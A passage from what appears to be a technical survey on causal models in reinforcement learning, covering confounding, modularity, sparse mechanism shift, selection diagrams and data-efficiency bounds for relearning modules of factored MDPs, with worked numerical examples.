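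The error can be much larger. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a stock-control problem in which a hidden operating error affects the manager's orders, the profit and the next day's stock. In the manager's records, every combination of stock level and order earns 0.1 a day on average, so no order looks better than another. With a discount factor of 0.9, the manager's policy is worth 1 in total and the best policy is worth 8.2.

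Schulte and Poupart prove that the two probabilities agree when the model conditions on every direct cause of the action. An agent that learns from its own experience can meet this condition because it has access to whatever its choices depended on. An agent that learns from someone else's records can also meet it if the situation was fully visible. Their example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that first trained on games between human masters, where the whole position was on the board. The later journal version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), states the test as whether the learner could itself carry out the policy that produced the data. The agent in the ring fails this test because it cannot hear the fan.

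The guarantee covers only what the model includes. If an agent chooses its actions from a camera image but fits its modules to four variables extracted from the image, anything else in the image that influenced its choices can act as a confounder, even in data the agent collected itself.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues contrast POMDPs with "causal MDPs", which have hidden confounders, while Schulte and Poupart treat confounded MDPs as a kind of POMDP. The second description seems more useful here, because the fan noise is an unobserved state variable and a correct POMDP would predict the effect of every action. The confounding comes from the operator's policy, which produced the logged actions but is not part of the POMDP.

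### Modularity in Pearl's sense

So far, a module has meant a part of the model that someone can specify separately. Pearl's modularity is a claim about the world, that intervening on one variable changes only that variable's module. The deletion rule for do(X = x) relies on this. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* proves that a modularity-based definition of causal Bayesian networks is equivalent to the usual global definition.

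A factored MDP can predict perfectly without having this property. Suppose someone clips the mail to the robot's tray so that it can't fall off. In the model with the arrow from coffee to mail, we replace the mail module with "always kept", and the predicted chance of a spill stays at 0.3, which is correct because the clip doesn't steady the cup. If we make the same replacement in the model with the arrow from mail to coffee, the coffee module uses its entry for "mail kept", and the predicted chance of a spill wrongly falls to 0.18.

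Both models correctly predicted the effects of every action on the robot's list. A factored MDP only has to do that much, because P(s′ | s, a) covers only the listed actions. A modeller could add "clip the mail" as another action with its own tables, and either model would then handle it correctly. But the robot would have to learn those tables from experience, whereas a causal model predicts the clip's effect before anyone has tried it.

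The same issue arises when an agent moves to a new environment, since a difference between environments is often like an intervention that someone else has made. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, such differences usually alter few causal modules. The hypothesis does not cover modules that merely predict well.

### Marking which modules differ

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the selection diagram to show differences between environments. It is a causal graph that two environments share, with an extra node, usually drawn as a square, pointing to each variable whose module may differ. If no square points to a variable, the modeller assumes that its function and noise have the same form in both environments. For the two offices described earlier, one square would point to machine 3's next condition, another to machine 2's warning light and a third to machine 4's reward.

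AdaRL's masks on θ mark changes much as a selection diagram does. AdaRL also assumes that a few numbers describe how a module differs, which a selection diagram does not require. A selection diagram, however, allows for hidden common causes and treats every arrow as causal, so it can be used to determine whether a causal effect measured in one environment can be calculated for another, a property called transportability.

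Suppose the administrator has run experiments in the first office and knows how often machine 3 survives with a quiet fan and with a noisy one. The second office is dustier, so the fan is noisy on 30 per cent of steps instead of 10. If the only square points to the fan noise z, then, writing P* for probabilities in the second office,

P*(works | do(leave alone)) = Σ_z P(works | do(leave alone), z) P*(z) = 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

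The first factor comes from the old experiments, and the administrator only has to listen to the fan in the new office to get the second. If a square also pointed to machine 3's next condition, the machine might respond differently to a noisy fan there, and the administrator would need new data on that response. The reliability of the calculation therefore depends on the decision to leave out that square, which data from the first office alone cannot test.

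### Language-model agents with several modules

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) applies these ideas to agents in which a large language model chooses the actions and separate components carry them out. A shopping agent, for example, might use one service for payment and another for delivery. If the agent learns only which events tend to follow which, it may mispredict what happens when it changes a payment itself.

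Their main theoretical result concerns a system with linear effects and normally distributed noise, in which a hidden variable influences both the action and what happens downstream. They compare the best possible predictor trained on passive observations with the true causal model. When the agent acts, the first has a larger mean squared error. If each component's state is a single number, the difference is

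extra error = (γ T V μ)²

Here μ is the shift in the hidden variable's average between observing an action and taking it. The product γV measures how strongly the hidden variable affects the component where the agent acts, and T adds up the effects along all causal paths from that component to the one being predicted. More passive data can't reduce this error. The error is zero if there is no hidden influence (γ = 0) or if the effects along different paths cancel out.

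A real agent also has to learn the causal model. Song and Cai propose CausalCompose, which learns a rule for each component and draws an arrow between two components after it observes a change in one followed by a matching response in the other. The causal model is certain to predict better only if the extra error described above is larger than the errors in the learned rules, which can also grow as they pass downstream.

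The agent must also have found the arrows. If each trial has at least a probability q of changing the source component and a probability r of detecting the response, and the trials are independent, then

chance of missing any true arrow ≤ (number of true arrows) × e^(−Nqr)

where N is the smallest number of trials for any true arrow. With ten arrows, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 14 trials for each arrow are enough to bring this chance below 5 per cent.

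This result does not cover false arrows, which is a serious gap because CausalCompose keeps an arrow after a single match. If two unrelated components matched by coincidence in 2 per cent of trials, the method would have about a 25 per cent chance of drawing a false arrow between them after 14 trials and an 87 per cent chance after 100.

Simulations support the theory. As the strength of the hidden influence rose from 0 to 1, the passive model's mean squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed near 0.040. With no hidden influence, the causal model had almost no advantage, as Schulte and Poupart would predict.

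Song and Cai also tested agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and on household tasks in a text-based world. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Method | Shop | Airline | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38 | 18 | 42 |
| Model of observed sequences | 33 | 33 | 37 |
| True causal graph supplied | 52 | 24 | 43 |
| CausalCompose | 55 | 39 | 50 |

CausalCompose did best on all three, but it also blocks actions whose prerequisites are missing and checks results afterwards, so the graph may not explain its whole advantage. Without these checks, supplying the true graph helped a great deal in the shop, made almost no difference in the household tasks compared with having no world model, and did worse than the sequence model for the airline. Presentation also mattered, since in one comparison on the customer-service tasks, highlighting the current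 goal raised success with the same true graph from 45 to 75 per cent. None of these tests measured whether a hidden common cause was present, so only the simulations provide evidence that confounding explains the passive model's errors.

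## Why would a change affect only a few modules?

A factored model saves work in a new environment only if few of its modules differ there, and the definition of a factored MDP doesn't make that likely. The second office could have differed from the first in every machine, light and payment. The usual reason for expecting fewer differences comes from research on causal models and combines two easily confused claims.

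### Independence and sparsity

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) states the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the module for one variable when that variable's parents in the graph are its direct causes. Under the principle, changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, which is Pearl's modularity again, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others.

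Their example compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations stand at different altitudes in the two countries, so the joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ. But altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both, so a rule that predicts temperature from altitude should carry over from one country to the other. The reverse rule may not, because those predictions also depend on how many stations stand at each altitude.

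Schölkopf and colleagues propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually do not affect all the causal mechanisms at once.

Even if mechanisms change independently, many of them may change at once. Suppose a system has 20 mechanisms, and each one changes in a new environment with the same probability, independently of the others. On average, two mechanisms change if that probability is 0.1, and 18 change if it is 0.9. The mechanisms are equally independent in both cases, but an agent can reuse most of its model only in the first.

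Changes can also be sparse without being independent. Suppose the bad light, the unreliable machine 3 and the double pay always occur together, but the office has hundreds of other modules that never change.

### One change in two orders

A two-variable example shows why the hypothesis is about causal modules in particular. Let X = 1 mean that the server room is hot and Y = 1 mean that a heat alarm sounds. Heat triggers the alarm, which sounds with probability 0.9 in a hot room and 0.1 in a cool one. In summer the chance of a hot room rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but the alarm still works as before.

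| Order | Module | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (X → Y) | room | P(X=1) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| | alarm | P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | alarm | P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse (Y → X) | alarm | P(Y=1) | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| | room | P(X=1 given Y=1) | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| | room | P(X=1 given Y=0) | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Both orders describe the same distributions exactly. In the causal order one number in one module changes, while in the reverse order all three numbers change, across both modules. The three changes are also tied together. If q is the new chance of a hot room, the reverse modules must contain

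P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.8q

P(X=1 given Y=1) = 0.9q / (0.1 + 0.8q)

P(X=1 given Y=0) = 0.1q / (0.9 − 0.8q)

so learning the new P(Y=1) would reveal the other two. The reverse modules therefore fail the independence principle as well as the sparsity hypothesis.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that this pattern is general for two variables. If X causes Y and either causal module changes, both reverse modules change. The proof assumes faithfulness, which here rules out exact cancellations. A cancellation would occur if the room stayed as it was but the alarm got worse in two ways, sounding with probability 0.5 in a hot room and 0.2 in a cool one. P(Y=1) would then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, the same as before, so only one module would change in either order.

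Data from a single environment cannot distinguish two Markov equivalent graphs, but apart from such coincidences, a change in just one causal module reveals the arrow's direction. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from a formal version of independence, in which each mechanism has its own parameter and the parameters vary independently across environments. The paper builds on an earlier theorem for the case where both parameters vary. Independence can identify the direction even when changes are not sparse, because the modules of the reversed graph would vary together.

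Time order orients most of the arrows in a factored MDP, but not those within a step. For example, the office robot sometimes spills its coffee and then loses the mail. If a smoother floor reduces the chance of a spill from 0.3 to 0.1, only one number changes in the model with an arrow from coffee to mail. In the model with the opposite arrow, the chance of losing the mail falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and the chance of a spill when the mail is safe falls from about 0.18 to about 0.05. Both of that model's modules change, although the two models predicted equally well on the old floor.

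### What counts as one change?

We could still object that someone might change P(Y) and leave P(X given Y) alone, which would make the reverse order the sparse one. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, answer this objection with the example of a ball on a track. A child places the ball at position X on a slope, and two light barriers measure its speed Y after it rolls down to the flat part.

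An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes P(X) but not P(Y given X). Moving the light barriers further along, where the ball has slowed down, changes P(Y given X) but not P(X). Each change takes one simple action. To change P(Y) while keeping P(X given Y) fixed, someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the speed measurement, and match the two changes exactly.

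The argument depends on which actions count as elementary. It counts replacing the child as one action and the carefully matched pair as two. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept this dependence and use it to define causal direction. In their definition, X causes Y if every elementary action changes either X or the relation between X and Y, but not both.

Their urn example shows how much the choice can matter. A player has an urn of red and blue balls and may swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, or add or remove a red ball. A swap changes the number of blue balls but keeps the total fixed, while adding or removing a red ball does not change the number of blue balls. By their definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could make the same swaps but add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue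 ones.

On this view, it is partly true by definition that one elementary action changes at most one module. We still need to test whether two environments usually differ by only a few such actions. That seems likely when a technician has replaced one machine, but much less likely when a different company has built the second office from scratch.

### The choice of variables

Sparsity also depends on the variables. Suppose two quantities evolve separately:

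x₁′ = 0.9x₁ + noise

x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + noise

Another modeller describes the same system with axes turned by 45 degrees, using u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Substitution gives

u′ = 0.7u + 0.2v + noise

v′ = 0.2u + 0.7v + noise

If the original noise terms are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are the new ones. Both models are then valid factored models and make the same predictions. Now suppose that in a new environment the coefficient 0.9 falls to 0.7. The first modeller changes one number. The second has to change all four, because the rules become

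u′ = 0.6u + 0.1v + noise

v′ = 0.1u + 0.6v + noise

One local change now affects both modules. An agent that learns its own variables from camera images could easily end up with u and v, because its predictions within one environment would give it no reason to reject them.

The agent can use the number of arrows as a clue, because the original model has two and the rotated one has four. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) proves a related lemma that, under certain conditions, a linear change of variables can only reorder the variables if the resulting description is at least as sparse as the true one. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the approach to more general models, though it may recover the variables only partially. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) applies a similar idea to how hidden factors produce observations,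 and treats factors as independent if every description that mixes them is strictly denser.

The clue disappears if both coefficients are 0.9. The rotated rules are then u′ = 0.9u + noise and v′ = 0.9v + noise, which are just as sparse as the originals. Only a change can then distinguish the two descriptions. The original variables are better if a new environment slows only x₁, and the rotated ones are better if it slows only u. So the objection that no system has sparse changes in every set of variables seems right. The hypothesis has to be that the changes an agent will actually meet are sparse in some usable set.

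### Modules that only appear to change

If a model omits a variable, a module can appear to change even when its mechanism is the same as before. For example, a model that leaves out machine 3's fan gives the machine a 0.95 chance of surviving in the first office and 0.85 in the dustier one. The machine responds to its fan the same way in both offices, and the probabilities differ only because the fan is noisy more often in the dustier one.

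Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, give the general form for a variable X with an observed cause W and a hidden cause Z:

X = αZ + γW + noise

If the average of Z changes from 0 to δ, the expected value of X given W = w changes from γw to γw + αδ, even though α, γ and the noise stay the same. When Z has several children, they all appear to change together. In the server room, a single failed air conditioner could look like a fault in every machine.

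Adding the missing variable to the model restores sparsity. With gravity included in the Cartpole model, for example, only its value differs between environments.

Selection, which occurs when a record's chance of entering the data depends on its contents, affects more modules. Suppose the administrator of the hot room keeps every record in which the alarm sounds but only one in ten of the others. The room and the alarm have not changed, yet in the remaining records the chance of a hot room rises from 0.20 to 0.54. The alarm's apparent chance of sounding rises from 0.90 to 0.99 in a hot room and from 0.10 to 0.53 in a cool one.

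Nanavati and colleagues prove that hidden common causes and selection produce different patterns of apparent change. Suppose there is one hidden variable and only its mechanism changes. For almost all parameter values, a hidden common cause then makes exactly its children appear to change. A changed selection rule makes all the ancestors of the selection variable appear to change. Their algorithm, STRUBI, finds groups of variables whose modules tend to change in the same environments. It attributes a group's changes to selection if the group contains most of its own ancestors, and otherwise to a hidden common cause.

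The researchers tried STRUBI on measurements of eleven proteins and other molecules in human immune cells. Three pairs of molecules had overlapping changes, which fits known links between their signalling pathways. The researchers then removed one protein, PKC, from the data to create a hidden common cause. STRUBI classified the problem correctly and found three of the four molecules that PKC directly affects. When they kept only samples with high PKC before running STRUBI, it correctly detected selection and found six of the eight ancestors.

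STRUBI cannot test the sparsity hypothesis, because it assumes that the true changes are independent and that each mechanism differs in fewer than half of all pairs of environments. If many mechanisms really changed together, STRUBI would tend to attribute the changes to a hidden variable.

Hidden variables seem to be a common problem in practice. In tables of social and economic data, P(Y given X) changes frequently, which *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, by contrast, the images change more often than their relation to the labels.

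Sparsity can help even when a confounder is hidden. In *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) study a treatment and an outcome with a hidden common cause, where the treatment's effect is the same in every environment. Their method can estimate that effect if only one parameter varies between environments. They prove that the data no longer determine the effect if the noise distributions of both the hidden cause and the treatment vary.

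### Counting changes to find the graph

Perry and colleagues turn the hypothesis into a way of choosing between causal graphs. Their mechanism shift score for a graph G compares every pair of environments and counts the modules that differ:

MSS(G) = Σⱼ (number of pairs of environments in which P(xⱼ | pa(xⱼ)) differs)

where the parents are those in G. Here is the score for the heat alarm in three environments. Environment A is the original, B has a hot room 60 per cent of the time, and C has the original room but an alarm that detects heat with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9.

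| Environments compared | Modules that differ if room → alarm | Modules that differ if alarm → room |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 4 | 6 |

The causal graph has the lower score when environments are compared in pairs. Comparing all three at once gives a tie, because both modules vary across them in either graph. In simulations with error-free tests for changes, pairwise comparison recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments. A standard method that pooled the environments did no better than it did with data from a single environment.

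The main results are that no graph can score lower than the true one, and that with enough environments the true graph is very likely to be the only one with the lowest score. Let ρ be the probability that a given mechanism differs between two environments, and suppose it is the same for every mechanism. Among M Markov equivalent graphs and with n environments,

chance that the true graph is the unique minimum ≥ 1 − M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

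where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. Three variables that are all connected have six equivalent graphs. With ρ = 0.5, this bound guarantees a 95 per cent chance of success from 34 environments. With ρ = 0.1 it takes 102, and with ρ = 0.9 also 102. Very rare changes provide little information, and very common ones make the graphs hard to tell apart.

These guarantees require faithfulness, independent changes, the same causal graph in every environment and no hidden common cause that varies within an environment. The administrator must also know which data came from which environment. On an immune-cell dataset with nine experimental conditions, the graph with the lowest score mostly agreed with the accepted protein network, and other studies also dispute the direction of the arrows that disagreed. This is encouraging, but the score only had to choose the directions of the arrows, because Perry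 and colleagues started from the accepted network's equivalence class. They also stress that sparse mechanism shift is a hypothesis about causal systems and is hard to verify.

### How many mechanisms change in real data?

Direct measurements are scarce. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) studied natural differences between countries using 85,851 responses to 37 World Values Survey questions. They treated each country as an environment and fitted a model with three hidden variables, which they interpreted as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. For each country, the model estimated which of the three variables' mechanisms differed from a shared baseline.

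They found only "mild sparsity", although the model's prior was that 10 per cent of mechanisms would change. Many of the changes were small, so fewer mechanisms changed substantially. The model also assumes that the hidden variables produce survey answers in the same way everywhere. If people in one country understood a question differently, this could appear in the model as a change in their values.

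Garg and colleagues therefore restate the hypothesis to say that changes with non-negligible effects are sparse. In their tests on simulated data, removing the minimum size for a change improved the model's fit, but the share of mechanisms it wrongly labelled as changed or unchanged rose from 26 to 55 per cent. Without the minimum, the model fitted chance fluctuations as many small changes.

The restatement matters because the number of changes we can detect depends on the amount of data. Garg and colleagues show that if a test is to keep the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates at or below η, the number of samples N must satisfy

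N ≥ 2(1 − η)² / KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Take η = 0.1 and machine 3's chance of working, which was 0.95 in the first office. A drop to 0.80 requires at least 18 samples, while a drop to 0.94 requires at least 1,700 or so. With enough data, an administrator might find that every machine in the second office differs slightly from its counterpart in the first. An agent could still keep most of its old modules if the differences were too small to affect its decisions.

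Changes in laboratory experiments are more likely to affect only a few modules, partly because experimenters often choose interventions with narrow targets. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) assumes that each genetic or chemical perturbation of a cell changes few mechanisms. A model built on this assumption had a strong advantage on simulated data, and results on two real datasets suggested that sparsity may help with transfer and interpretation. The benefit was smaller when perturbations had weak effects or reached only a few of the hidden variables.

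## How much data does it take to relearn one module?

If only machine 3 differs in the second office, an agent that keeps its other modules should need less data than one that starts from nothing. The size of the saving is easy to misjudge, because every time step provides data about all the machines at once.

### Regret and sample complexity

Regret is the reward an agent loses because it does not yet know the best policy. For each episode, we subtract the value of the policy the agent used from the value of the best policy, then add up the differences. Sample complexity is the amount of data an agent needs to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable, while a clinical trial needs a guarantee on sample complexity.

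Suppose an agent stores an undivided table for S states and A actions, and acts for T steps in episodes of H steps each. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) gives the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee as order √(HSAT). Steier gives the sample complexity as order SAH³/ε² episodes when the rules may differ at each step of an episode. Both grow with SA, which is 80 for the ring of four machines and about 22 million for a ring of 20.

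### Bounds for a known graph

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) showed that an agent that knows the graph can avoid this growth. The agent counts its visits to each entry in each module's table and treats an entry as known once its count is high enough. It then plans in a modified model where any unknown entry leads to a penalty. Either some near-optimal policy stays within the known entries, or some policy has a reasonable chance of soon reaching an unknown one, where the agent can learn more. The number of actions this takes is polynomial in the number of table entries, not the number of states. But the required number of visits to each entry grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the visits by 16.

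Osband and Van Roy gave the first near-optimal regret bounds. Their algorithms track a range of plausible tables for each module, which narrows as data arrive. When all modules have the same size, the expected regret of one of these algorithms is at most

15 n H √( J K T log(2nJT) )

where n is the number of modules, K is the number of values each variable can take, and J is the number of rows in each module's table. H and T are the episode length and total number of steps, as before. Apart from the constant and the slowly growing logarithm, the bound is of order nH√(JKT).

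In the ring, a machine's two parents and the choice to reboot it are yes-or-no inputs, so K = 2 and J = 2³ = 8. The bound is of order 16H√T for four machines and 80H√T for 20. The same kind of analysis for an undivided table gives HS√(AT), which is about 36H√T for four machines and 4.8 million H√T for 20.

Two later papers tightened the factored bound. Osband and Van Roy control the error in the whole distribution of each variable's next value, while Tian and colleagues control only the error in the expected future reward, which removes the factor √K. Tian and colleagues also reduce the dependence on H. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) improves the bound by a further factor of √n. It uses the fact that the variances the modules contribute to an episode's total reward add up to at most H², so they cannot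 all be large.

| Bound | General form | Four machines | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for an undivided table | √(HSAT) | 8.9√(HT) | 4,693√(HT) |
| Tian and colleagues | n√(HJT) | 11.3√(HT) | 57√(HT) |
| Chen and colleagues | √(nHJT) | 5.7√(HT) | 12.6√(HT) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and covers only the regret from learning transitions. With four machines, factoring barely helps, and Tian and colleagues' bound is slightly worse than the undivided one. With 20 machines, both factored bounds are far better. Chen and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(HJT) for modules of equal size, so a gap of √n remains.

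These bounds describe how regret grows but are poor predictions of its actual size. If the administrator can earn at most one unit per step, regret can never exceed T. Yet with four machines and episodes of ten steps, Osband and Van Roy's full formula exceeds T until T reaches about 130 million.

All these results assume that the agent knows the graph, and learning an unknown graph takes more data. They also cover only the amount of data needed, not the computing time. Osband and Van Roy assume that the agent has a planner that can find a good policy for any factored model. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) gives an efficient planner for a class of problems with linear value functions, but the regret is larger by a factor of √J.

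### Why errors add

The next state's probability is a product of n factors, so we might expect errors in the factors to multiply into something much larger. In fact they at most add. Take two modules that give probabilities a and b to some pair of outcomes, and estimates a′ and b′. Then

|ab − a′b′| ≤ b|a − a′| + a′|b − b′|

Now sum this over all pairs of outcomes. The b's sum to 1 and so do the a′'s, which leaves the error of the first module plus the error of the second. Repeating the step for n modules gives

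d(P, P′) ≤ Σᵢ d(Pᵢ, P′ᵢ)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. For a yes-or-no variable, d is the difference between the two models' probabilities of a yes. Osband and Van Roy prove the inequality for a distance twice as large, which doesn't affect the argument.

In the second office, one entry in machine 3's table is 0.80 instead of 0.95. If an agent uses its old model there, its probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.15, no matter how many machines are in the ring.

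If m of the n modules have changed and the agent's models of the others are exactly right, then n − m terms in the sum are zero and only the m changed modules need new data. Real estimates are never exactly right, and any error the agent brought from the old office stays in the sum, because new data on machine 3 does not correct a poor model of machine 7.

### Relearning a machine in a ring of 20

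Hoeffding's inequality tells us how many visits one table row needs. If an agent estimates a probability from N independent yes-or-no outcomes, the chance that its estimate is off by x or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nx²). For an error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

This number is large enough for any true probability, but it is often larger than necessary. For a probability near 0.95, the normal approximation gives about 73.

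The agent can't choose which row it visits at each step. Suppose each machine is working on 90 per cent of steps, independently of its predecessor, and consider only steps without a reboot of machine 3. The expected number of steps for 738 visits to each row is:

| Machine 3 now | Predecessor now | Share of steps | Steps for 738 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 81% | 911 |
| working | down | 9% | 8,200 |
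| down | working | 9% | 8,200 |
| down | down | 1% | 73,800 |

Relearning all 20 machines would take about as many steps as relearning one, because each step shows the next condition of every machine and so adds a visit to one row in each of the 20 modules. After 73,800 steps without reboots, the agent would have about 738 visits to the rarest row of every module.

If the administrator can set the machines' conditions at will, four settings are enough to take every machine through all four combinations of its own condition and its predecessor's: all working, all down, and the two patterns in which working and failed machines alternate around the ring. Running 738 trials of each setting, or 2,952 in total, is enough to learn every no-reboot row of machine 3, and the same trials are enough to learn those rows for all 20 machines.

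*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method for an agent that can sample any state and action. The method divides the modules into groups whose members share no inputs, and varies all the inputs in a group together. In the ring, the odd-numbered machines can form one group and the even-numbered machines another. When a few groups are enough to cover all the modules, the number of samples needed depends on the size of the largest module instead of the sum of all the modules' sizes.

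They write that earlier factored methods used each sample for only one component, but this is not true of the algorithms that learn as they act. Kearns and Koller's agent updates every relevant table after each experience, and Tian and colleagues' algorithm adds one to a counter for every module at every step.

### Where the saving comes from

Even if all 20 modules can learn from the same steps, relearning only one takes less data, partly because its estimate can be less accurate. Suppose the agent wants its prediction for the whole ring to be within 0.05 in total variation. If only machine 3 needs relearning and the other modules are accurate, machine 3's error can be as large as 0.05, and 738 visits to the current row are enough. If all 20 modules need relearning, the simple sum of their errors allows each only 0.0025. The required visits grow with the inverse square of the error, so each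 row then needs 400 times as many, or about 295,000. (Requiring all 20 estimates to be right at once, with 95 per cent confidence, raises this to about 535,000.) In general, under this simple bound, relearning m modules instead of all n reduces the visits needed per row by a factor of (n/m)².

This overstates the benefit because it assumes the worst case, in which the errors of all 20 modules push the prediction in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel. The squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, takes this into account:

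h²(P, P′) = 1 − Σₓ √( P(x) P′(x) )

For products of distributions, the quantities 1 − h² multiply, so the joint h² is at most the sum of the modules' h² values. When an agent estimates a yes-or-no probability from N visits, h² averages about 1/(8N). Total variation is never more than √2 × h, so with m relearned modules,

average error of the joint prediction ≤ about ½ √(m/N)

For an average error of 0.05, each row in use needs about 100 visits if one module has changed and 2,000 if all 20 have. The number of visits per row now differs by a factor of n/m, or 20. These figures are for average error, not a 95 per cent guarantee, so the 100 is not comparable with the 738 above.

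Even n/m can overstate the saving, because an agent needs to make good decisions, which doesn't necessarily require an accurate joint prediction. Chen and colleagues' analysis of variance suggests that the saving depends on how much of the variation in future reward passes through the changed modules. The factor of n/m would be about right if all machines mattered equally, but if most of the reward came from machine 3, relearning it alone could take almost as much data as relearning everything.

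The agent also saves steps by keeping its estimates for rare situations. Suppose machine 7 has a backup power supply that runs on one step in 10,000. Collecting 738 visits to the backup-power row of its table takes about 7.4 million steps, which the agent can skip if machine 7 is the same in the new office. Keeping old estimates can also save many steps within a module. In the second office, only the most common row of machine 3's table has changed, so an agent with this information could relearn that row in about 911 steps and keep the three rarer rows.

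Learning about rare situations often sacrifices reward as well as taking a long time. To find out how machine 3 behaves after its predecessor fails, the administrator might have to leave machine 2 down on purpose. Someone relearning the whole ring would have to do the same with every machine.

These savings shrink if the changed module has a rare row that matters. The agent then has to wait until it has visited that row enough times, whether or not it keeps the other 19 modules, and by then it has also collected plenty of data about them.

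### Using a simpler model when data are short

An agent with little data can also ignore weak dependences. If it drops the arrow from machine 2 to machine 3, the two rows in which machine 3 is working merge into one. The agent visits the merged row on 90 per cent of steps, so 738 visits take only 820 steps, compared with 8,200 for the rarer of the two original rows. The merged row's estimate converges to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.475 ≈ 0.90. This is off by about 0.05 when machine 2 is working and by 0.43 when it is down, and more data will not reduce either error.

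Lu and colleagues call this approximate factorization. They bound the error in the estimated value of any state and action by

ε + γ Δ_P / (1 − γ)² + Δ_R / (1 − γ)

The first term is the sampling error, which falls as data accumulate. The other two are the bias from splitting the model imperfectly, where Δ_P is the largest resulting error in any transition probability and Δ_R is the largest error in the reward. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies transition errors by 90. The office robot can spill its coffee and lose its mail in the same step, and treating these events as independent causes an error of 0.105, which makes the bias term about 9.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the bound is very conservative in this case. But in a large state space many tiny errors can add up, so total variation would be a safer measure than the largest single error.

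In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the best split depended on the amount of data. They generated random problems that did not factor exactly, each with four state variables that could take five values. With few samples, splitting the model into four parts gave the smallest error. With more samples, two parts did better, and with the most samples, the undivided model did best.

They also tested the method on a battery at a wind farm, with a state made up of wind power, electricity price and stored energy. Their model ignored the weak effect of wind on price. With 60,000 data points, about a year's worth, it reduced penalty costs by 19.3 per cent compared with an undivided model. An agent that has just entered a new environment also has limited data, so it might leave the weaker arrows out of the changed module at first and restore them later.

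### Bounds that depend on how much has changed

The calculations for the ring assumed that the agent knows which module has changed. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent without this knowledge. It has data from a source environment whose transition probabilities differ from the target's by an unknown amount. The paper shows that even if every row of the table is close to its source version, in the worst case the agent needs as much target data, up to a constant factor, as it would with no source data. A change can be large enough to affect the best policy and still take as much data to detect as learning the row from scratch.

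The source data become useful if the agent knows that every changed row has changed by at least some amount β. It can then detect the changed rows and reuse the others. Qu and colleagues' algorithm for this case needed fewer samples than a leading online method in a simple grid world. Their results are for undivided tables, but an agent with a factored model has the same difficulty if any of its modules might have changed slightly.

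General results on the benefit of transfer are scarce, as *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) points out. Much of the theory of changing environments uses a variation budget, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the total change in rewards and transitions from episode to episode. The budget measures the size of the changes but not how many modules they affect.

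Two recent results do depend on the number of changes. In *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes*, Chai, Chen and Yang (2025) describe transitions with a large matrix of coefficients and assume that the source and target matrices differ in only e entries. Given enough source data, their algorithm has regret of order √(eH⁵N) over N target episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The size of the matrix affects the bound only through those factors. But changing one module may change many coefficients.

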